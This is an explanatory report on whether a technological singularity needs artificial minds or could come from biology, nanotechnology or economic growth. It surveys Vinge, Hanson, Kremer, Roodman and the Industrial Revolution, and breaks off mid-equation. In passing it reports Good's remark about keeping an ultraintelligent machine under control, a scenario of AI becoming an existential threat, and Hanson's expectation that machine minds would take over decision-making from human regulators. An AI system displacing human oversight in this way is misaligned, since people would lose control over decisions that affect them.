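# Does a technological singularity require artificial minds, or could biology, nanotechnology or another technology cause one?

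## What does "technological singularity" mean, and who says it needs new minds?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technology changes human affairs so much that they cannot continue as before. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which a model stops working, as general relativity does at the centre of a black hole. Many writers on the future use it to mean the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human, usually artificial ones. Others apply it to any technology that would transform society quickly and deeply enough, which might include a cure for ageing or a way of building goods atom by atom. So whether a singularity requires artificial minds is partly a dispute about what the word means and partly a dispute about causes, which remains even when people agree on the meaning.

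### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest known use of the term comes from a 1958 tribute by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam to his colleague John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. History seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue" (reprinted in Sandberg 2009, *An overview of models of technological singularity*). The passage does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann seems to have had technology as a whole in mind, though one remembered sentence is weak evidence of what he believed.

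In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This mechanism depends on the machine's ability to design its own successor, which most inventions, such as steam engines, lack.

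Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to the mechanism. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay that he first presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and gave as its cause the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He said that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might happen in four ways:

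- Developers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably regard the users as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge's singularity requires superhuman minds, but they need not be artificial. All his routes except the biological one depend on better computer hardware, and he based his dates on the steady trend in hardware. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Later writers use the term more broadly, to mean raising human intelligence through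 biology, drugs, implants or close work with computers.

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why superior minds should matter so much more than other inventions. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, using a mental model of the world, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Entities that could run such trials at much higher speeds would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

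Vinge knew that von Neumann had used the word before him, but thought von Neumann meant "normal progress". For Vinge, superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He explains later in the essay why he would not count such riches as a singularity, even though they sound like a fairly serious break in a society's continuity. He imagines that the machines never wake up. Hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off, because people cannot automate the design work needed to improve it further. The result would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. On this view, progress is limited by the human capacity to design and manage complicated things, which new materials and gadgets do not increase.

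### Wider uses of the word

Many people have used the word without Vinge's condition. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. Several centre on superhuman intelligence, but others don't require a new kind of mind: technological growth that keeps accelerating, technology that speeds up the making of better technology, a crisis caused by society's increasing complexity, or the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. He noted that hardly anyone defends the literal version, in which progress becomes infinite.

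Sandberg lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil under accelerating change. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, supplies more capable methods for the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which includes AI. Kurzweil's view does not fully support either side of the dispute, because biology and nanotechnology contribute to his singularity but he gives the most weight to superhuman AI and expects people to merge with it.

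People still use the term loosely. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, defines a singularity as a time when progress becomes extremely fast "because of AI or other technologies". It adds that people have used the term inconsistently and that the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, no longer uses it much. Company heads still use it, though. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world was now in the singularity, but he described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description is much closer to accelerating change than to the sudden runaway Vinge expected.

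### What belongs in the definition

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine one concept of the singularity instead of a dozen. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list for the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology.

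One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguished three claims often combined under the word "singularity": progress becomes extremely fast, which he called "verticality"; superintelligence appears; and nobody can predict beforehand what follows. Sandberg credits this division to Bostrom and saw the same three groupings in the wider literature. The claims are logically separate, since progress might become very fast without any superior mind, and a superior mind might behave in ways that people could foresee fairly well.

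Bostrom (1997), in an early version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He deliberately left open what it would be made of, so it could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. Even a definition of the singularity that requires superintelligence therefore allows, in principle, for a biological singularity.

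In his replies, Vinge narrowed his concept to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than past advances. He regarded verticality as a plausible side effect. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity because, as he had argued in 1993, tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. He accepted Sandberg's point that people could reasonably use the word "singularity" in several ways, and said that his own use covered one particular form of progress and its consequences.

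In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the list, Hanson concluded with disappointment that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but had not made them part of the concept. This description of the two points is a little unkind but accurate.

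Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century include superintelligence, along with acceleration and discontinuity. By discontinuity he meant a turning point in human history, whether it takes hours or decades. He divided the accounts into two scenarios. In one, AI surpasses people and may become one of the greatest threats to their existence. In the other, people merge with their technology, amplify their own intelligence, and leave disease, ageing and hunger behind. Eden thinks the popular press constantly confuses the two.

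That argument depends heavily on the word "careful", since several of the meanings on Sandberg's list don't include superintelligence and would fail Eden's test. Eden also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank the next step above the earlier emergence of other complex systems. If he is right, superior minds could arrive without a singularity.

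These definitions can settle the question without any evidence. If a singularity must involve superintelligence by definition, then a nanotechnology that emptied every factory on Earth without creating superior minds would not count. If the word covers any radical change, then new minds are not required. To avoid assuming either answer, this report defines the break separately from its cause. It uses von Neumann's sense, that human affairs cannot continue as before, so a society's institutions, roles and expectations do not carry over. In ordinary adaptation, people adjust them as they go. People have given three quite different answers about what could cause such a break.

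### Better minds, more minds, or no new minds

Vinge holds that a singularity requires minds better than human, whatever they are made of. His most direct argument concerns adaptation. In the post *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, Vinge (1998) explained that he preferred "singularity" because people had met technological horizons before, and the human mind was innately flexible enough to adapt to them. He thought the coming change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, so that only people who had augmented themselves might adapt to it easily.

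The argument assumes that the flexibility of individual minds limits how much change a society can absorb. This is open to challenge, because societies also adapt through courts, markets, schools and generational turnover. A change might happen too fast for these even if everybody fully understood it.

Vinge's definition allows for biology, but he thought machines were the more likely cause. Three days earlier, in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) had ranked the outcomes he considered most likely. He put a very abrupt takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first, and no singularity at all second, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle fusion of humanity and its machines into something like a single organism. He mentioned the biological route in the same post but did not rank it.

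Other writers emphasize that digital minds could be copied. A digital mind runs as software, so whoever controls the hardware can copy it, pause it or run it at a different speed. It may be an AI or a whole brain emulation (also called an upload), which is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The effects could be very large even if digital minds were neither conscious nor cleverer than ordinary people. Hanson has long made this argument, as has Holden Karnofsky, a more recent writer on AI and the long-term future. Sandberg's review of growth models similarly suggests that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if "mental capital" can be copied. Skilled people are scarce and slow to raise, and copying would remove that limit. Hanson also uses a different criterion for a singularity from Vinge, who asks whether people could still understand what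 was going on. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) treats a singularity as a switch of the world economy to a faster mode of growth.

Vinge granted that uploads sidestep most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. But he thought that in their most conservative form they would give only "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. To show that strong superhumanity would require more than speed, he asked readers of his 1993 essay to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Even so, he allowed that a population of fast uploads would amount to a form of superhumanity to the outside world.

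Vinge's argument depends on how intelligent the new minds are, while the copying argument depends on how many there are. If genetic enhancement produced a few thousand people more brilliant than anyone before them, that might well satisfy Vinge. It would hardly fit the copying argument, because these people would still take about twenty years to grow up and nobody could duplicate them. A hundred million emulations of competent engineers would fit the copying argument but not Vinge's, or at most would count for him as weak superhumanity.

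There are also people who think that a singularity needs no new minds at all. John Clark, whose words Hanson quoted in the exchange among Finney and colleagues, called AI only one path, named nanotechnology as another and quantum computers as a possible third, and observed that one path is enough. Hanson answered that he would have to hear why the rate of new insights should rise so astronomically. That is a fair demand on anyone who takes this position.

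In the simplest growth model that Sandberg reviews, the stock of knowledge X grows according to dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates, and X reaches infinity in the model at a finite date.

A fuller model adds labour L and capital K, and has technology A improve according to dA/dt = B·K^β·L^γ·A^θ, where the constant B includes the effect of the shares of capital and labour that go into research. A fixed share of output becomes new capital, which makes further research easier. Even if the population stays constant, growth can still become infinite in finite time when θ + β is greater than 1, even if neither exponent exceeds 1. This doesn't require more people or cleverer ones, because accumulated inventions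 and equipment together speed up research enough.

The infinity need not be literal. Sandberg quotes the view that such a point in an equation signals an abrupt change of regime in the real system, much like a phase transition. The reply's weakness is that it depends entirely on the exponents. It shows that an explosion is possible without new minds, but not that any particular technology would push θ + β above 1.

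Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, gave a different account of a singularity without new kinds of mind. He suggested that it had already happened, or was under way, as a product of language, money, writing and law. These let people form large, long-lived and flexible firms, which make things that no one person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. He was willing to call these firms superintelligences. If he is right, societies have lived with superhuman intelligence for a long time, so its existence alone cannot be what breaks their continuity. But a firm fits Bostrom's definition badly, because it can decide only as fast as its meetings allow, and few people would credit it with more wisdom or social skill than its best employees.

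## What counts as a break in history?

A claim that some technology would break the continuity of history can mean several things, and a technology may do one of them without doing the others. Four tests keep them apart:

- Growth: the world economy starts to grow much faster and goes on doing so. A boom that fades after a decade does not count.
- Prediction: well-informed people could not have foreseen even the broad shape of what followed.
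- Institutions: the laws, occupations, forms of government and ordinary expectations that people relied on stop working, so that people have to replace them instead of amending them.
- Decisions: the choices that steer a society pass to somebody or something else.

The institutions test is closest to von Neumann's idea that human affairs could not continue as before. The other three describe things that might cause such a break or accompany it. Fast growth could overwhelm a society's institutions, for example, but institutions can also collapse without growth or new technology, as imperial Russia's did in 1917.

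Of the tests for a break in history, unpredictability is the easiest for ordinary events to meet. Nobody can forecast next month's share prices, for example, though people can say roughly how the market behaves over decades. The test is interesting only when people also can't predict the broad features of society, such as whether most adults will work for wages or whether states will exist. Eden explains this sense of the word "singularity" by comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. The comparison is probably too strong, since people who misjudge a new technology usually get some things right.

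### Hanson's growth modes

Growth is the easiest of the four to measure, and Hanson has done much of the work on it. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, he divides economic history into a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. For most of the past he has to use population as a stand-in for output, which is reasonable when nearly everyone lives close to subsistence and extra food mostly means extra people.

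Over roughly 2 million years of foraging, the population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. About 10,000 years ago some people began to farm, and the farming population then doubled about every 900 years. In the last few centuries the doubling time of world output fell again, to about 15 years. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Hanson thinks almost all inventions, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, happen within one of these growth modes without changing its growth rate.

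According to Hanson, growth can jump even though inventions arrive one at a time, because a fast-growing sector can exist for a long time inside a slow economy before anyone notices it in the totals. Suppose that 1% of an economy doubles every 15 years while the rest doubles every 900 years. At first the fast sector adds only about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. After about a century it is as large as the rest of the economy, and the whole economy grows at about 2.4% a year. Over the following decades, that figure rises towards the fast sector's rate of nearly 5%.

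Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this picture to estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong, with newer population figures for the distant past. He combined an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a equals 1, the two outputs add up. A larger value makes the switch sharper, because the new mode displaces the old one, and a smaller value makes it more gradual, because each mode helps the other. In his best fit, a was 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the much smoother switch to industry.

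Hanson then asked what another switch of the same kind would look like. If growth sped up by 60 to 250 times, the present doubling time of 15 years would fall to between about three weeks and three months. The 2008 article instead gives "a week to a month". That range may come from his fitted model, in which the economy is still moving into an industrial mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and 250 gives about 38 and 9 days, close to the printed range.

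Other assumptions give very different answers. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short post to an email list. Hanson (2000) wrote in the December 2000 version of his longer paper that the pattern "weakly" suggests a doubling time measured in days. *Singularity, part 2*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, objects that an endless series of equally large jumps would itself lead to infinite growth. It proposes instead that each jump is about a quarter of the size of the last, so a factor of 15 would follow factors of 250 and 60.

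| Assumption about the next switch | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|
| Output now doubles every 15 years, and growth speeds up 60 to 250 times | 3 months to 3 weeks |
| Hanson's fitted model, with an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years and jumps like the last three | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Hanson's simpler model, a sum of four exponential terms | 18 days to 4 years |
| Foresight Institute's shrinking jumps | 1 year |

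No single row is strong evidence, because each extrapolates from only two or three earlier switches. The timing is even less certain. When Hanson refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it gave nearly the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but put the full arrival of industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. The refitted model therefore predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. Even so, the slowest growth in the table, a doubling every four years, is about 19% a year. A doubling every year is well above the 30% a year that people usually call explosive growth.

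### One curve or several steps?

Other researchers see one accelerating curve instead of Hanson's series of steps. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth had sped up more or less continuously since prehistory, because more people produce more ideas and better technology supports more people. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman built on Kremer's and Hanson's work and added random shocks to the curve.

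Both versions fit the equation g = s·y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy or population, and s is a constant. This is the simplest model in Sandberg's review, with φ = 1 + B. Kremer's figure for B was 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. Roodman estimated about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

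If the growth rate is g₀ today and B is above 0, the equation reaches infinity 1/(B·g₀) years from now. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, reports a pattern equivalent to B between 0.5 and 0.75. With growth of 1% a year, its model reaches infinity after about 200 years, which matches the formula for B = 0.5. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but the curve implies that growth should speed up again.

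What counts as a break depends on whether growth came in steps or followed a smooth curve. If it came in steps, the Industrial Revolution was a departure from everything before it, but if it followed a curve, the revolution may have been roughly what earlier growth would have led people to expect. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that it looks almost perfectly on trend when doubling time is plotted against world output on logarithmic scales, though the group calls this analysis "very crude" and has no considered view. A smooth curve has no point where one era ends and another starts, so a break on it would have to be defined as the point where growth becomes too fast for institutions to keep up.

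Hanson's steps fit the historical estimates better, with an average error below 2%, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004. But his models have more adjustable parameters, so they should fit better. When Roodman fitted his version to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820.

A bigger difficulty is that much of the ancient data is speculative. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological estimates of population and found very little support for a long accelerating trend. He thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. In a detailed reply under his post, one commenter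 accepted much of his criticism of the data but not his conclusion. The commenter argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the only period with figures anyone trusts, so doubts about the earlier figures mostly leave people believing what they believed before. This is a fair point, but it also implies that the ancient record adds little to the case for another acceleration.

The recent record is better measured, and it fits neither reading well. World output has doubled about three times since 1965, but annual growth has fallen from around 6% to around 3%. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding (2021) notes that nearly all growth rates from 1600 to 1970 were in the high percentiles of Roodman's model, while those from 1980 to 2019 were in low and mostly falling percentiles. He takes this as a sign that the model is becoming a worse description of the world. Roodman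 answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether this one is different. Vinding also argued from a slowdown in computing. He was wrong on at least one point there, since the largest AI training runs did not stop growing in 2018, but the model's poor fit since 1980 does not depend on that argument.

Nearly everyone accepts a more modest claim. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky notes that the period since the Industrial Revolution has been much shorter than the earlier phases and that growth has been dramatically faster, whatever the reason. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a similar "ignorance" view: growth has sped up a great deal before, we don't really know why, and so we should give some probability to its happening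 again. That view seems about right. The record shows that the growth rate can jump and stay up, but not that another jump is due or which technology would cause it.

### Adaptation as a race

Whether growth causes a break in history depends on whether laws, habits, jobs and institutions can adapt as fast as conditions change. They adapt at very different speeds. Prices can move in a day, but a firm may need a year or two to reorganise, a legislature several years to write a law on an unfamiliar subject and correct its mistakes, and a profession a decade or more to train people in new skills. Some expectations change only because younger people grow up with different ones.

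We can therefore learn little from the total size of a change alone. Farming altered almost everything about how people lived, but a population that doubles every 900 years grows by only about 2% in a thirty-year generation. Few farmers can have felt they were living through a revolution, though foragers who lost their land to them may have felt it sharply. At the pace of industrial growth, output quadruples in a generation. People notice that, and their institutions struggle with it, but they have time to pass laws, build schools and try again when something fails.

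Hanson's next growth mode would leave governments almost no time to respond, since a large country can spend several years on one complicated law. If output doubled every three months, it would grow about 65,000-fold within a four-year term of government. IEEE Spectrum also gives his estimate for a switch as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution. The economy would be doubling every year within three years of first clearly departing from normal fluctuations, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

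Institutions can sometimes change quickly, however. In 2020, many governments closed their borders and began paying people to stay at home within weeks, using existing laws and agencies. Most of those measures were temporary, which made them easier to accept than permanent ones. Hanson expects that very fast growth would favour organisations in which fast machine minds held the key positions, and would leave slow human committees and regulators with little influence. If so, society might keep up with the growth only by changing who makes the decisions, which would be another kind of break.

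People can adapt to a technology without foreseeing its problems. io9's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen* gives penicillin as an example of a "Singularity-level" technology that solved one terrible problem and created another, because bacteria evolved resistance. The article goes too far in claiming that people ended up just as vulnerable to disease, since average life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900. But people often do adopt a technology, discover the damage and then start to repair it. This works as long as the damage arrives slowly enough and leaves somebody able to repair it.

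### The Industrial Revolution under the four tests

Judged by growth, the Industrial Revolution easily counts as a break in history. The economic historian Mokyr (2018) estimates that about 97% of recorded history came before sustained growth began, when growth was slow, intermittent and reversible. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser chose six measures of human welfare and power that he could track from 1000 BC to AD 2000: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies. All six turn sharply upward (or, for poverty, downward) shortly after 1800.

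By the estimates Muehlhauser used, world output per person stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars a year, in 1990 prices, from ancient times until 1800. It reached 300 dollars by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years before the Industrial Revolution, and it has risen by about 36 years since. Muehlhauser found no other change of remotely similar size in recorded history, even from wars and plagues that killed several per cent of humanity. The start of farming might compare, but it came before written records.

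Muehlhauser's early figures are rough. He drew some of the ancient trends as gently rising lines because no real data series exists, and his figures for energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West. He found no long-run measure of happiness or of people's ties to one another, so his figures cover health, wealth and power more than welfare as a whole. Still, the errors would have to be enormous to remove the bend. He also notes that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, so even a major medical advance can be very small next to the change after 1800.

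The Industrial Revolution was slower at its centre than these charts suggest, which gave institutions more time to adapt. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the gradualist view associated with the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in which the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the factory at first transformed only a few tiny sectors. This slow start is compatible with a lasting jump in growth, and is roughly what we would expect from Hanson's account of a small, fast-growing sector.

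There is a fairly strong case that people failed to predict the social effects of industrialization. According to io9, pamphlets of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were full of forecasts of a new age of leisure, and the conditions that Friedrich Engels found in industrial Manchester would have stunned reformers of fifty years earlier. Those reformers knew that machines would make more goods, but they did not foresee the cities that grew up around the factories.

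Whether institutions broke with the past depends on the length of time considered. DeLong observes that even in the oldest professions, our ancestors would find the pattern and rhythm of today's work almost unrecognisable. By Muehlhauser's figures, fewer than 1% of people lived in a democracy in 1800. Somebody who skipped from 1750 to 1950 would have known how to fill few of the roles they found. But people lived through the change gradually. In Britain, parliaments, courts, banks and churches carried on throughout, while reformers added factory laws, trade unions and public schools piece by piece. The old order did not survive the two centuries, but in most decades people adjusted it as they went. Societies that met industry suddenly, through conquest, often had no chance to adjust in this way.

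The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He finds all the usual signs of a singularity in that period: exponential growth in technology that even geniuses could not extrapolate, a disorienting change in how people lived and thought, the end of old limits of distance, and the joining of people to machines. He also counts markets and modern bureaucracies as vast inhuman systems that process information and control people.

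That last point bears on the decisions test, because nobody sets the world price of wheat, and an official may apply a rule without having had any part in making it. Shalizi says markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent as we experience intelligence, so he does not need Damien Sullivan's claim that firms are superintelligences. But people still made up the markets and staffed the bureaucracies, and they could vote to change both, go on strike, or overthrow the government. Decisions moved to different people and new procedures but stayed under human control, so the Industrial Revolution passes the test only in part.

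If Shalizi is even mostly right, the Industrial Revolution, the best-documented break in history, happened without artificial or superhuman minds. That counts against the claim that only new minds could cause a break. But the Industrial Revolution consisted of many inventions and a new way of producing them, spread over more than a century, so it does not show that a single new material or machine could cause one.

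According to Eden, Chaisson denies that the next step would be special because of its place in a trend in energy rate density, the energy that flows through each unit of mass in a given time. Chaisson uses this measure to trace a line from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes, with superintelligence as the next point. He may be right about the cosmos, but a measure that puts galaxies and aeroplanes on one scale is too coarse to show the end of a legal system or a way of earning a living. The line could therefore be smooth over billions of years even if the change were very abrupt for the people alive at the time.

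### Printing and nuclear weapons

A technology can jump suddenly without causing a break in society. AI Impacts has measured such jumps by how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, each one delivered at once. Suppose the record length for a bridge had been rising by 10 metres a year, and a new bridge then beat the record by 1,000 metres. That would be a century of progress in a day. It would shorten some journeys, but the towns at either end would keep the same mayors and schools and much the same jobs. The measure compares a technology with its own past record, so it doesn't show how much of society depends on that record.

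Printing is the opposite case, a technology with huge social effects that took centuries to show up in growth. Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the 1450s, but in Hanson's simpler model the first mode faster than farming does not dominate world output until about 1730. The Foresight Institute essay treats printing and science as the informational half of a jump and industry as the physical half. There is some evidence that the two halves are linked. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still needed about a century to double. But China had printed books for centuries before Gutenberg without an industrial revolution, so printing cannot have been enough by itself.

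Printing meets the prediction test better, since hardly anyone in 1450 could have expected newspapers or the Reformation. It had mixed effects on institutions. Scribes lost much of their trade, and the Western Church lost its unity after decades of pamphlets and more than a century of religious war. Universities, monarchies and courts survived, and rulers responded with censorship, licensing and, in England in 1710, a copyright law. More people could join arguments once limited to the clergy and the educated few, but much the same kind of people still made the decisions. Societies eventually kept pace with the changes, though some suffered terribly.

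Nuclear weapons were an abrupt technical jump. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives. But they don't count as a break in economic growth. According to IEEE Spectrum, world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no particular technology had much visible effect on the figures. The result on prediction is mixed, because physicists saw the bomb coming, but few people in 1945 would have expected that no state would use one in war again for the rest of the century.

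Institutions changed considerably in response to nuclear weapons. Governments built their strategy on deterrence, signed treaties against testing and the spread of weapons, and set up an international agency to inspect reactors. They used existing armies, alliances and diplomats to do this, and for most people work and family life went on as before. (A full-scale nuclear war is a separate matter.) The largest change was in how decisions were made. A missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, much too fast for a legislature to debate a reply, so nuclear states prepared their responses in advance and left the final order to a very few people. This was a striking concentration of power, but human officials still held it.

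## Why might only copyable minds speed up growth?

Most inventions, including printing and nuclear weapons, have not visibly boosted world output. According to the argument for copyable minds, this is because a technology changes the growth rate only if it improves nearly all production. Human labour is the one input that nearly all production uses, and it is expensive. People also produce the ideas that growth depends on, so a cheap way to copy people, or software that could do their work, would speed up the search for further ideas, while a better factory would mostly supply more goods.

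### Improving the worst investment

In 1998 Hanson asked what one technology would have to do to cause explosive growth. He treated growth as a market for investment, in which savers fund the projects that current technology allows, starting with the most profitable. They stop when the next project's return is too low to persuade anyone to put off spending. The least profitable project they fund sets the market rate of return.

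Hanson thought competition would mostly keep a technology from raising growth if it only made some of the good projects extremely profitable. Hardly anyone owns the right to a future project, so investors race to be first and start as soon as they expect a normal return, even if the project would pay far better later. His example was Microsoft, whose hold on PC operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but whose rivals had tried harder to win that position because they could see how much it would be worth. Races like this use up most of the extra return. If people see a technology coming and it improves only a moderate number of projects, it may not change the growth rate at all.

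To speed up growth, a technology therefore has to raise the return on the worst investment anyone makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Hanson lists land, energy, specialised skills, distribution, legal services and regulatory approval among the things production needs. Any of these that lagged behind would become a bottleneck. For instance, generating electricity almost for free would do little in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it.

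Hanson's equations also show how large the improvement has to be. Let p be the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, and let n be population growth, which was then about 1.4%. Let x be the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the fraction of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. With a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk, the economy's total growth rate is

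(p − n) · x / (1 − x).

Hanson put x at 68% in 1995, which gives growth of 3.4%. If x were 90%, the formula would give growth of about 14%, and if x were 98%, growth of 78%. The difficulty is finding enough good projects. If investors keep half the benefits of what they fund, the worst project funded in 1995 returned about 10% a year, counting the benefits to other people. For the economy to grow by 14%, the worst project funded would have to return 32%, and for it to grow by 78%, 160%.

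Hanson did not think any technology so far had met this condition. He found it hard to see how a single new technology could, though all new technologies together might. His estimates of x rise from 13% in 1750 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continued, x would come close to 100% around 2150. The forecast is fragile because the 1750 figure uses data from only two countries and the trend could stop at any time.

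He also wanted anyone who expected one special technology to get there sooner to explain, in standard economic terms, why it would improve almost everything at once. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, he gave such an explanation himself for machines that could do human mental work.

### What a free input is worth

Hanson's explanation was that the whole economy is permanently short of human time and attention. Wages make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries, and he thought much of the rest indirectly paid for labour, such as the earlier work of people who built up a company. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a similar figure for American private business, where labour's share of income averaged 65% between 1950 and 2023, ranging from 43% in farming to 80% in retail. Manufacturing, by Hanson's figure, made up less than 10% of US GDP in 2008,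 and he thought even radical nanotechnology would only make the capital for manufacturing much cheaper.

Making an input free raises output more when that input takes a larger share of spending. Suppose a country spends 100 units of resources a year, 10 of them on manufacturing, and products need their inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. If manufacturing becomes free, what used to cost 100 units costs 90, so the country can make 100/90, or about 1.11, times as much. In general, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − share). If labour, with its share of two thirds, became free instead, output could triple.

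In practice, firms can often substitute a cheap input for an expensive one. Economists often describe this with the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which firms spend a constant share of their budget on each input, whatever its price. If an input's price falls to a thousandth of its original level, firms get 1,000 times as much of it for the same money, and output rises by a factor of 1,000 raised to the power of that input's share of spending.

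| Input and its share of costs | Input becomes free, fixed proportions | Input becomes 1,000 times cheaper, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 10% | 1.11 times | 2 times |
| Labour, two thirds | 3 times | 100 times |

Labour's figure is much higher than manufacturing's on either assumption. The exact share of manufacturing hardly matters, since a share of 15% would raise its ceiling only from 1.11 to 1.18. But the choice of assumption makes an enormous difference for labour, whose figure is 3 on one and 100 on the other. How easily machines and materials can replace one another matters at least as much as the cost share that Hanson emphasised.

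All these gains happen only once. If output normally doubles every 15 years, an extra 11% equals about two years of growth, a tripling equals 24 years, and a hundredfold gain equals a century. If the hundredfold gain arrived within a decade, growth would average 58% a year and then fall back to its old rate. Few societies would find such a decade easy, but a temporary boom does not meet the growth test. The comparison of cost shares is a good reason to think cheap labour would matter more than cheap factories, but not a reason to expect growth to stay high afterwards.

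### Output that pays for more minds

A lasting change in the growth rate would have to come from ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea at once. As Coefficient Giving puts it, one factory's use of a new solar panel design doesn't stop another from using it, whereas two factories can't use the same worker or machine at once. Doubling workers and machines roughly doubles output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it.

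Let A be the level of technology, L the number of people, and k a measure of how inventive they are. The simplest equation for the growth of ideas is

dA/dt = kAL.

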